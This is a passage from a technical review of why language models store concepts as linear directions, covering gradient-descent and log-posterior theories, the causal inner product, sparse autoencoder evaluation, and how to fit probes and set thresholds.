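Here $u$ is the difference between two contexts' embeddings, and $v$ is the difference between two tokens' unembeddings. The sum $u + v$ keeps its direction and grows, while the difference $u - v$ shrinks, so $u$ and $v$ end up pointing the same way unless they start out exactly opposed.

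Jiang and colleagues combine the two results to show that if all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, gradient descent aligns the concept's difference vectors with one another and with the difference between the embeddings. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy this starting condition, and the simulations suggest that it is unnecessary.

They also show that accurate prediction requires a large inner product between the two kinds of difference. If the model makes "king" 99 times as likely as "queen" after "He is a", and the reverse after "She is a", the inner product is 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. Two vectors can have that inner product if they are very long and nearly perpendicular, or if they are shorter and nearly parallel. Both are compatible with accurate prediction, but the gradient descent result is a reason to expect the second.

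The proof covers one concept, two contexts and an unlimited number of training steps. Its simplified loss compares each token only with its partner, whereas the softmax compares it with the whole vocabulary. The proof also leaves out contexts that settle several concepts at once and the network that computes embeddings from text. Jiang and colleagues chose this subproblem because they expect the zero probabilities to dominate the directions in the full problem. Driving a probability towards zero requires very large distances between vectors.

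The omitted contexts could matter a great deal. "Her Majesty is a" separates "queen" from "king", but it rules out both "man" and "woman", so it doesn't train the model to separate those two. Separating each pair is then a different classification problem, and the two problems may have different maximum-margin directions. This happened in the paper's three-concept illustration. When a model learned only from contexts about the first two concepts, the second concept's difference vectors were parallel among tokens with the same value of the first concept, but not across its two values. A fuller set of contexts removed the problem, but no theorem covers that case.

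The argument also depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which are rare in real language. If "queen" follows a male context once in a thousand times, perhaps in a joke, the best log-odds are about 7, and training stops increasing them there. A finite training set does contain zeros, because most long contexts occur in it only once, with a single next word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from these zeros, using a matrix that records whether each word ever follows each context in the training text. Zhao and colleagues had proved in 2024 that factorising this matrix gives the geometry of a well-trained model's vectors, and the 2025 paper traces latent concepts to patterns in the same matrix. This account does not need to assume a list of binary concepts at the outset.

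### Right angles between concepts

Jiang and colleagues also predict the angle between the directions of two concepts. They argue that the directions should be perpendicular if the concepts are unrelated, meaning that the graph separates them.

Compare "I met a" with "The ruler of a kingdom is a". The second context settles royalty, but the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same in both. A model that has learned these odds must therefore have

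$$\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)\cdot\big(f(\text{The ruler of a kingdom is a})-f(\text{I met a})\big)=0.$$

The token difference for gender is perpendicular to the change in the embedding when the value of the royalty concept is fixed. The gradient descent result suggests that each concept's embeddings and unembeddings also share a single direction. If so, the token differences for royalty and gender are perpendicular to each other.

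This reasoning also works for correlated concepts, although the theorem covers only unrelated ones. "King" and "queen" are both royal, so learning that the person is royal multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, even if a larger share of royals than commoners are men. However, correlation can prevent a concept from having a single direction.

Directions were also nearly perpendicular in the simulations, whatever the graph. Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation. The inner product within a concept has to be large, so the difference vectors become long. The inner product between concepts often has to stay small, and long vectors with a small inner product have a cosine near zero.

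### The inner product that training leaves free

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, and the training objective does not settle that. Park and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix $A$ to all the unembeddings and its inverse transpose to all the embeddings without changing a single probability:

$$\big(A^{-\top}f(x)\big)\cdot\big(A\,g(y)\big)=f(x)\cdot g(y).$$

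In the four-token example, suppose we add each token's second coordinate to its first, which moves "king" from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and subtract each context's first coordinate from its second, which moves the context about the ruler from (3, 0.2) to (3, −2.8). "King" still scores 2 × 3 − 2.8 = 3.2, and the other three scores also stay the same. But the gender difference is now (2, 2) while the royalty difference is still (2, 0), so the angle between them has changed from 90 degrees to 45. The difference vectors within each concept remain parallel. The function that the model computes therefore determines whether these vectors are parallel, but the angle between concepts also depends on the choice of coordinates.

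*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* extends the point to comparisons between embeddings and unembeddings. A change of coordinates transforms difference vectors and the weights of linear probes by different rules. The cosine between them therefore has no meaning without a specified inner product, which the linear representation hypothesis does not provide. The claim that a concept's embedding and unembedding directions match has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues appeal to the training algorithm here, because the loss is the same in all these coordinate systems but gradient descent from ordinary random starting values behaves differently in different ones.

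Park and colleagues instead choose the inner product to fit the concepts. They define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts, meaning those whose values can combine freely, are perpendicular. Finding it directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a word at random from the list, learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of possible inner products, with one free number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers, and simply set them all to one. This gives

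$$\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\,b,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. Using this formula amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and then measuring angles in the ordinary way. In the altered four-token example, it restores the right angle.

The causal inner product also converts between the direction for reading a concept off a hidden state and the direction for steering. The reading direction comes from differences between tokens. The steering direction, which is added to the hidden state, must raise the concept's log-odds without changing those of other concepts. Under the assumptions of Park and colleagues, multiplying the reading direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}$ gives the steering direction. This is useful because pairs of words that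 differ in only one concept are much easier to find than pairs of texts that do.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, each with between 4 and 63 word pairs. For every pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the difference between the two left-out words extended along it. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Most concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product, except within clusters of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs.

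Adding the gender direction to the final embedding of "Long live the" changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen". Across 15 such prompts, it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king". This adds little independent evidence, because the experiment measures the same geometry again. Adding a vector to the final embedding shifts the log-odds of a pair of words by exactly the inner product of that vector with the pair's difference vector.

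The ordinary inner product did surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. It did worse for the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B it did not capture meaning at all, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary geometry to gradient descent, but Gemma is trained by gradient descent too, so its result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also supports whitening, reporting that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembeddings found no meaningful features without it.

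But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that whitening pushes token vectors still further apart, and would make them exactly perpendicular if the space had as many dimensions as there are tokens. In its experiments, which used the code of a follow-up paper with the same inner product, words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated objects, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", also came out nearly perpendicular. The experiments gave the same results even with random, untrained unembeddings.

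Lee and colleagues agree that these results weaken the evidence based on right angles. The results do not weaken the finding that pairs for the same concept are nearly parallel, because random vectors would not line up that way. This distinction matters for later work that uses the causal inner product as a measure. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, treats values near zero between language concepts as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. That inference needs a comparison with arbitrary concepts, which would often give values near zero too.

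### From seven concepts to LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues ran simulations to test whether full training on the latent variable model, including the parts that the proofs leave out, produces directions. They built random graphs of three to seven concepts, joined by arrows instead of lines. They gave each concept a random probability of being on, between 0.3 and 0.7, for every setting of the concepts that point to it. Training worked as in the simulations with gaps, but the data now included every assignment and every three-valued context. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

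The table gives the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept. The first three columns of results are for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The last column is for Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight.

| Concepts | Among unembeddings | Among embeddings | Between the two | Between the two, Adam |
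|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.929 |

High dimensionality cannot explain these strong results. Random directions in seven dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.38 in size, so the concepts were unlikely to be nearly perpendicular by chance. The log-odds theorem probably doesn't explain the results either, because the concepts depended on one another and their conditional log-odds never exceeded 0.85. Smaller dimensions made the vectors somewhat less parallel, but Jiang and colleagues judged the effect minor. The simulations therefore support the claim that the latent variable model and gradient-based training are together enough to produce directions. They cannot show that real models have directions for this reason,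 because the simulated data were built to follow the latent variable model.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, reusing the 27 token concepts. Broadly as in the simulations, difference vectors for the same concept partly lined up, and those for different concepts were almost perpendicular. They then tested the newer prediction that a concept's direction in the embeddings should match its direction in the unembeddings.

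For language, they took sentences and their translations from a collection of books in French and Spanish, French and German, English and French, and German and Spanish. For each language pair, they drew 150 samples, discarded very short and very long passages, and averaged the differences between the embeddings. They compared this average with the token directions of all 27 concepts. The similarity was relatively high for the matching language pair, almost as high for related language pairs, and low for unrelated concepts.

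They also used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and take some knowledge of the world to interpret. In one pair, a man can't lift his son because he is so "weak" or so "heavy". The researchers kept pairs whose distinguishing word came near the end, and compared the difference between the two contexts with the difference between their distinguishing words. The cosine averaged 0.042 (maximum 0.161) when the contexts and words matched, and 0.011 (maximum 0.081) when they didn't. The average was higher for matching pairs, as predicted, but a cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees.

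Another comparison was between the Winograd contexts and the 27 token concepts. The highest similarities were about 0.3. Two of the top three matches were sensible, linking "wide" and "narrow", and "short" and "tall", to the concept of size. The highest, 0.311, linked the male–female concept to a pair of sentences about a mother and her newborn daughter, in which "a very charming woman" changes to "a very charming baby". The mother and daughter are both female, so the sentences do not differ in gender.

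Jiang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the complexity of natural language and of large models. They add that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension, in which case the cosine is a poor measure. Both explanations are plausible, but if the second is right, some concepts are not stored as single directions, and the theory was meant to explain why they are. The researchers also write that the partial alignment strongly validates their theory, which overstates the evidence. To predict well, a model must raise the scores of French words relative to Spanish ones in a French context. The embedding difference must therefore have a positive inner product with typical word differences between the two languages, whatever algorithm trained the model. The gradient descent theory's distinctive prediction is a cosine near 1, and the cosines measured in LLaMA-2 are far lower.

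### Frequent facts and middle layers

Where directions appear in the network is another difficulty for the theory. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues and Park and colleagues cover only the final embedding, but Lee and colleagues point out that linear probes and steering usually work best much earlier. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Most of the non-linear representations found so far, however, come from the last layer. If the softmax were the main cause of linearity, one would expect the opposite. Lee and colleagues treat the discrepancy as an open problem.

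Frequency in the training data may be another cause. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could take a model's hidden state for a subject, such as a country, to the representation of a related object, such as its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and tended to fail for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives even though the models knew both kinds of fact well, so a model can learn a relation without storing it linearly.

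A linear map between subjects and objects is a looser structure than one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so this finding does not contradict the gradient descent theory. The finding may even fit the theory, since frequent combinations give training more opportunities to align the vectors. But the theory does not predict how often a concept must appear in training before the model acquires a direction for it, and Lee and colleagues caution that the link with frequency may be only a correlation. Liu and colleagues derive linearity from the probabilities that a well-trained model must assign to its concepts, without relying on an argument about the training algorithm.

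## What the hidden state stores when a concept is still uncertain

A ruler's thick beard makes it more likely, but not certain, that the ruler is male. Jiang and colleagues' prediction rule ignores such hints. The concept "male" is still binary, because the ruler is either a man or a woman, but the probability that it applies can take any value from 0 to 1. If a hidden state stores this probability, readings of the concept from that state will be graded too.

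Log-odds are a convenient scale for beliefs because the contributions of independent clues add. Suppose a ruler is equally likely to be a man or a woman, so the log-odds are 0, and texts mention a thick beard nine times as often for kings as for queens. By Bayes' rule, a mention of a thick beard adds ln 9, or about 2.2, which raises the belief in "male" to 0.9. Another independent clue of the same strength would raise the log-odds to 4.4 and the belief to 0.988. The log-odds are about 4.6 for a belief of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. Certainty would need infinite log-odds, so beliefs can approach a hard bit but never reach it.

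This makes steering experiments harder to interpret. If a film review changes smoothly as the experimenter adds more of the sentiment direction, sentiment itself may come in degrees, or the model may be growing more confident about a binary concept.

### The log-posterior theorem

Liu and colleagues try to prove that training makes a language model store beliefs of this kind. In their model, concepts are discrete but need not be binary. A topic variable, for example, could take the values "sports", "politics" and "technology". The concepts can depend on one another in any way, and different concept assignments can produce the same text. The probability of a context $x$ followed by a token $y$ is

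$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c).$$

The formula relies on the strong assumption that once we know the concepts, the context provides no further information about the next token. The concept set must therefore cover everything that affects the next token, including grammar and the name of someone mentioned three sentences earlier.

The posterior $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of an assignment after reading the context. Let $\ell(x)$ be the list of its logarithms, with one entry for every assignment. The theorem states that

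$$f(x)\approx A\,\ell(x)+b,$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all contexts. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any assignment $c$ that is compatible with the context and the token,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues average this equation over all assignments, weighting each by its probability given the token alone. They then subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$, which cancels the softmax's denominator and leaves $f(x)\cdot(g(y)-g(y_0))$ on the left. With enough tokens, they can solve these equations for $f(x)$. In the solution, the terms with $\log p(c\mid x)$ become $A\,\ell(x)$, those with $\log p(y\mid c)$ become $b$, and those with $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ form a remainder that must be negligible.

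The diversity condition guarantees that the equations have a solution. It requires enough tokens for the differences between their unembeddings to span the whole embedding space. This seems safe to assume, since *Concept Component Analysis*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, checked it on three Pythia models and found tokens that covered all but the last few dimensions well.

The other conditions are meant to make the remainder small. The context and the next token together must almost determine the assignment, so that the most likely assignment has probability $1-\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ close to zero. The total variation condition requires the distributions over assignments implied by any two tokens used in the proof to have a total variation distance far below $1/|\log\epsilon|$. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities,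 so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The coverage condition requires that, in a given context, replacing one of these tokens with another changes the log-probability of any relevant assignment by at most $\delta$, which must also go to zero.

The proof also assumes that the language model has learned the true probabilities exactly. Learning them almost exactly may not be enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models that make nearly the same predictions but whose hidden states differ by a non-linear transformation.

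### A million assignments or twenty numbers

Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 assignments, so $\ell(x)$ has more than a million entries, while the embedding of the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096. A linear map from $\ell(x)$ to the embedding must discard most of $\ell(x)$, and in general the embedding does not determine the individual entries. According to *Concept Component Analysis*, an earlier form of the theorem required as many independent token differences as there are assignments, which would limit this model to twelve binary concepts. The conference abstract of Liu and colleagues calls the linear map "invertible", but the current version of the paper no longer uses the word.

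The list shrinks dramatically if the posterior factorises, meaning that in a given context, learning the value of one concept tells us nothing about the others. Let $q_k$ be the probability that concept $k$ is on, and $\lambda_k=\ln\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}$ its log-odds. Then

$$\log p(c\mid x)=\sum_k c_k\,\lambda_k(x)+\sum_k\log\big(1-q_k(x)\big).$$

The sum of the $\log(1-q_k)$ terms is the same for every assignment. It cancels because each row of $A$ is built from differences between two probability distributions, and these differences add up to zero. That leaves

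$$f(x)\approx\sum_k\lambda_k(x)\,v_k+b,$$

with one direction $v_k$ per concept. Twenty concepts need only twenty numbers, and the strength of each concept in the hidden state is its log-odds.

For example, suppose a person is royal with probability 0.9 and female with probability 0.4. If the posterior factorises, the four assignments have probabilities 0.54 (royal only), 0.36 (both), 0.06 (neither) and 0.04 (female only). Their logarithms are −0.62, −1.02, −2.81 and −3.22. We can rebuild all four by starting with the constant −2.81, then adding the log-odds of royalty, 2.20, if the person is royal and the log-odds of femaleness, −0.41, if the person is female.

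One log-odds per concept is not always enough. In the earlier example of a guest who is either a king or an ordinary woman, both concepts may have log-odds of 0, and all the information is in the link between them. Storing one extra number for each pair of concepts would capture such links. Twenty concepts would need 210 numbers, which still fits easily into 4,096 dimensions.

*Concept Component Analysis* argues that the posterior approximately factorises when the context nearly settles every concept. This is true of the probabilities, but the theorem uses their logarithms, and the error in the logarithms grows as the concepts become more certain. Suppose a text describes a queen with probability 0.98 and an ordinary man with probability 0.02. Multiplying the separate probabilities for "commoner" and "male" gives the ordinary man a probability of 0.0004, which is 50 times too low. If his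 true probability were 0.001, the product would be 1,000 times too low.

Experiments with small networks are more encouraging. *Concept Component Analysis* simulated five interdependent binary concepts, which have 32 possible combinations of values, and gave the network a representation with only 10 dimensions. A linear probe still classified the concepts with 92.3% accuracy.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions the representation uses. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking the joint state of the processes takes 242 dimensions, while tracking a separate belief about each process takes 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95%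 of the variance in the hidden states fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would need 135. Larger networks with room for the full joint state gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues added dependencies that separate beliefs cannot capture, the networks still learned separate beliefs early in training, even though this made their predictions somewhat less accurate. They only gradually used more dimensions.

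### How much one token reveals

The total variation condition requires single tokens to carry little information about the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this intuitive because a token usually reflects only a few concepts. That is reasonable for "the" and "of". But if "king" means male with probability 0.99 and "queen" means female with probability 0.99, the distance between their concept distributions is at least 0.98. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the condition requires a distance far below 0.22. The proof could use only tokens whose distributions differ slightly, but solving for the embedding would then magnify the remainder.

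The coverage condition is more damaging. Applying Bayes' rule to two tokens gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x,y_1)}{p(c\mid x,y_0)}=\log\frac{p(y_1\mid c)}{p(y_0\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}.$$

The condition keeps the left side within $\delta$ of zero for every relevant assignment. As $\delta$ shrinks, the odds between the two tokens must become the same whether the concepts describe a man or a woman. Contexts that share a possible assignment must then give these tokens nearly the same odds. Since the differences between the tokens span the embedding space, either such contexts all get nearly the same embedding, or the differences are so small that the remainder no longer vanishes. The conditions therefore remove the variation the theorem is supposed to explain.

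*Concept Component Analysis* has a related problem. One of its lemmas uses the total variation condition to prove that a certain difference between tokens vanishes. The proof of the main theorem cites this lemma to discard the remainder, but the difference in the lemma is the term with $\log p(c\mid x)$, which carries the information about concepts.

If every token reveals the whole assignment, the logarithmic relation holds exactly. In that case, $p(c\mid x,y)=1$ for the token's own assignment, and the token's log-probability equals the log-posterior of that assignment plus a constant. Several synonyms can share an assignment, but tokens with different assignments have a total variation distance of 1, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues assume. The vocabulary again limits the number of concepts.

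When tokens give only weak evidence about a concept, the hidden state should store something closer to a probability. Suppose sentiment is the only concept. "Lovely" has probability 0.02 if the text is positive and 0.01 if it is negative, and these probabilities are reversed for "dull". The table compares the log-odds of "lovely" against "dull" with the log-odds for two equally common tokens that reveal sentiment completely. The model computes both log-odds from the embedding, so they show how much the embedding has to change as the belief about sentiment changes.

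| Belief that the text is positive | Log-odds, revealing tokens | Log-odds, "lovely" against "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

For the revealing tokens, the reading is the log-odds of the concept, which grow without limit as the belief approaches certainty. For "lovely" and "dull", the reading is almost proportional to how far the belief is from one half, and it reaches at most ln 2, or about 0.69. So if single tokens give little evidence about the concepts, as the total variation condition requires, the embedding should be roughly linear in the probabilities rather than in their logarithms.

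This fits the results of Shai and colleagues, who recovered beliefs from hidden states by linear regression on probabilities rather than log-odds. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did the same for transformers trained on the outputs of two simulated agents that responded to each other. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the beliefs about each agent's hidden state with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, log-odds are also nearly linear in probability between about 0.3 and 0.7, so only more confident beliefs can clearly show whether the transformer stores probabilities or log-odds.

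Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions produced intermediate predictions. This is direct evidence that a network can compute with graded beliefs about discrete variables. However, the method did not work for every process they tried, the networks were small, and the data were artificial.

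### From simulations to Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek

Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which a small network predicted one missing binary variable from the others. The variables were scrambled functions of a few binary concepts. With three concepts, a linear classifier identified the concepts more accurately as the number of visible variables grew. The theory predicts this improvement when the data determine the concepts more fully. The results also held for four to eight concepts with sparser or denser dependencies.

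The experiments on real language models used the 27 word-pair concepts of Park and colleagues. Each concept had an average difference vector and a trained linear probe. All vectors were scaled to length 1, and the experiments took the inner product of every difference vector with every probe. Under the theory, this product should be near 1 when the two belong to the same concept and lower otherwise. This pattern appeared in Pythia models, LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. For Pythia and LLaMA-2, it persisted when the difference vectors and probes came from separate halves of the word pairs, and a comparison with shuffled labels indicated that it was not due to chance. Eight new sets of pairs, including good and bad, authentic and fake, and dangerous and harmless, gave similar results on Pythia.

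These results suggest that concept directions exist but provide little evidence about beliefs. A probe that separates two groups of words tends to point from one group's average to the other's whether the hidden state stores log-odds, probabilities or hard bits. Low values for unrelated concepts are also unsurprising in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The prediction about probes also requires the context alone to nearly settle every concept. *Concept Component Analysis* measured how uncertain linear probes were about the 27 concepts. In Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.98 for the more likely value. But even if each of twenty independent concepts were that certain, the most likely combination of values would have a probability of only about two thirds. The words in the test also express their concepts openly,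 as "actress" does, whereas a half-finished sentence may leave many concepts undecided.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the total variation condition. As a stand-in for the posterior, they scaled the outputs of the 27 probes to add up to one, as if the concepts were mutually exclusive. The distances from a reference concept ranged from 0.075 to 0.294. Multiplying them by $|\log\epsilon|$ gave products between 0.022 and 0.086, which the researchers took as evidence that the remainder is negligible. But they estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.75, and the theorem requires it to be close to zero. The products are small only because $|\log 0.75|$ is about 0.29. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the largest would be about 1.35.

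### Probes as a ceiling for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts their units should match. Researchers usually measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds the hidden states, but it can do this well with units that people can't interpret. Liu and colleagues propose using supervised probes as an upper bound. A probe learns a concept from labelled examples, so its output should be a good estimate of the probability the model assigns to that concept. An autoencoder trained without labels can at best match the probe.

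The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 32,768 units, on the final hidden states of three Pythia models. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the unit whose output, after exponentiation, correlated best with the probe's output. On Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 across the four designs. Their own design, which encourages some units to vary together because concepts in text are related, scored highest. Correlations differed widely between concepts, ranging from 0.35 to 0.60 for the contrast between small and big and from 0.80 to 0.94 for turning an adjective into an adverb.

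The comparison reveals differences on individual concepts that the rebuilding error cannot show. But the probe is an estimate, often based on about fifty word pairs, so a unit that tracked the concept better than the probe would lose points for differing from it. Scores fell slightly when Liu and colleagues mislabelled some training examples or changed the balance between the two classes.

Small samples cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. The highest score on Pythia-2.8B, 0.995, was for the contrast between pronouns such as "he" and possessives such as "his", which has only four word pairs. With eight words, the best of 32,768 random units would typically reach a correlation of about 0.97.

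## Find a named concept with labelled examples

A supervised probe is a useful benchmark for other methods only if it detects the intended concept. To build one, the experimenter defines the concept, collects texts with and without it, chooses a layer and a position, estimates a direction, sets a threshold and tests the probe on new texts. Finally, the experimenter changes the hidden state along the direction and checks whether the model's output changes.

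### From a concept to a set of hidden states

The definition has to specify which examples have the concept. Plausibility comes in degrees, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) makes it binary by counting a statement as plausible if it is true in the real world. For positive sentiment, the definition needs a rule for mixed reviews and for polite reviews of bad films.

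The examples can be labelled ordinary texts or counterfactual pairs. Tigges and colleagues filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either two positive words or two negative ones. Every text then has the same topic and grammar, so a probe cannot use either to separate the classes. But a direction that works on one template may fail on ordinary prose.

Many researchers read the hidden state at the last position, because only that position can draw on the whole text. Others average the hidden states over all positions. Reading only the hidden states at emotional words would miss much of the sentiment, because models also gather it at neutral positions such as punctuation. Removing the sentiment direction at commas alone reduced the above-chance accuracy of Tigges and colleagues' model by 36%, nearly half the reduction from removing it everywhere.

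The layer matters because a concept's direction at one layer is a poor guide to its direction at another. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers where its two classes separated most. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.97.

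Experimenters usually try many layers and keep the best one. They should choose it using different texts from those in the final test, because otherwise its score will partly reflect luck. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) chose layers by how well each layer separated emotions such as joy and anger in two other datasets, using no sentiment labels.

### Three ways to estimate a direction

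Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average hidden states of the positive and negative texts. The simplest estimate is the difference in means:

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Fisher's linear discriminant also uses the covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, which describe how hidden states vary within each class:

$$d = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, instead chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

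$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The second term discourages large weights, and $w$ is the direction.

The estimates can differ. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. The difference in means points along the first coordinate and classifies 84% of texts correctly. Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8) and classifies 95% correctly, because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels much of the noise that the two share.

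For steering, the difference in means would work better here, because adding (1, −0.8) to a hidden state would also lower the second coordinate, which is unrelated to sentiment. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same distinction between a "filter", which separates the classes, and a "pattern", which describes how they differ. In a simulation with distracting noise, the logistic regression direction diverged from the true concept direction, while the pattern direction recovered it.

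A single direction with very high variance can dominate the difference in means. In the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Khan and colleagues found one direction that accounted for 99.7% of the variance among emotionally neutral texts. When they subtracted the average hidden states for four negative emotions from those for four positive ones, the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the sentiment direction from labelled film reviews. After they removed the dominant direction, the similarity rose to 0.60, and steering with the same strength had eight times the effect. Fisher's method reduces the weight of such directions automatically.

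But Fisher's method needs more data. The covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred texts cannot determine them. Increasing $\lambda$ helps, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the difference in means. Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and produces probabilities, so it is a good choice when labels are plentiful, but it overfits when there are too few. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate up to 4,097 typical points even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on so few training texts is almost no evidence that it has learned the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this problem, the control task, which gives each word a random label. If a probe learns these labels nearly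 as well as the real ones, it may only be memorising words.

The best method depends on the use. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label words with extreme readings in GPT-2 small. Its labels matched the logistic direction 89% of the time and the difference in means 80% of the time. In their test of reversing Pythia-1.4b's outputs, the difference in means did slightly better, at 17.4% against 16.8% for the logistic direction.

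### Setting the threshold

Suppose the average positive review has the hidden state (1, 2) and the average negative review has (−0.28, 1.04). The difference is (1.28, 0.96), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The projections of the two averages onto this direction are 2.0 and 0.4, so the midpoint threshold is 1.2. A new review with the hidden state (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4 and counts as positive, while one with (0.5, 1) has a projection of 1.0 and counts as negative.

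The midpoint is a good threshold if the two classes are equally common, their readings are equally spread out, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Training sets often contain equal numbers of both classes, but most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of texts, and a rule correctly detects it in 90% of those texts but also falsely detects it in 5% of the rest. In 10,000 texts, the rule makes 90 correct detections and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its detections are correct.

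Raising the threshold helps. If the readings in both classes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and a share $\pi$ of texts has the concept, the threshold with the fewest errors is

$$\tau = \frac{m_+ + m_-}{2} + \frac{s^2}{m_+ - m_-}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average readings. In the sentiment example, let $s$ be 0.4. If half the texts are positive, the second term is zero and the threshold is 1.2. If only 1% are positive, the threshold should be 1.66. At 1.2, the rule catches 98% of the positive texts, but only 30% of its detections are right. At 1.66, it catches 80%, and 91% of its detections are right. Which is better depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost.

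A logistic probe needs the same correction. If we train it on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, an output of 0.9 means log-odds of 2.2. For a concept present in 1% of texts, we have to subtract ln 99, or about 4.6, which lowers the probability to 0.08.

### Six hundred attributes and a lattice

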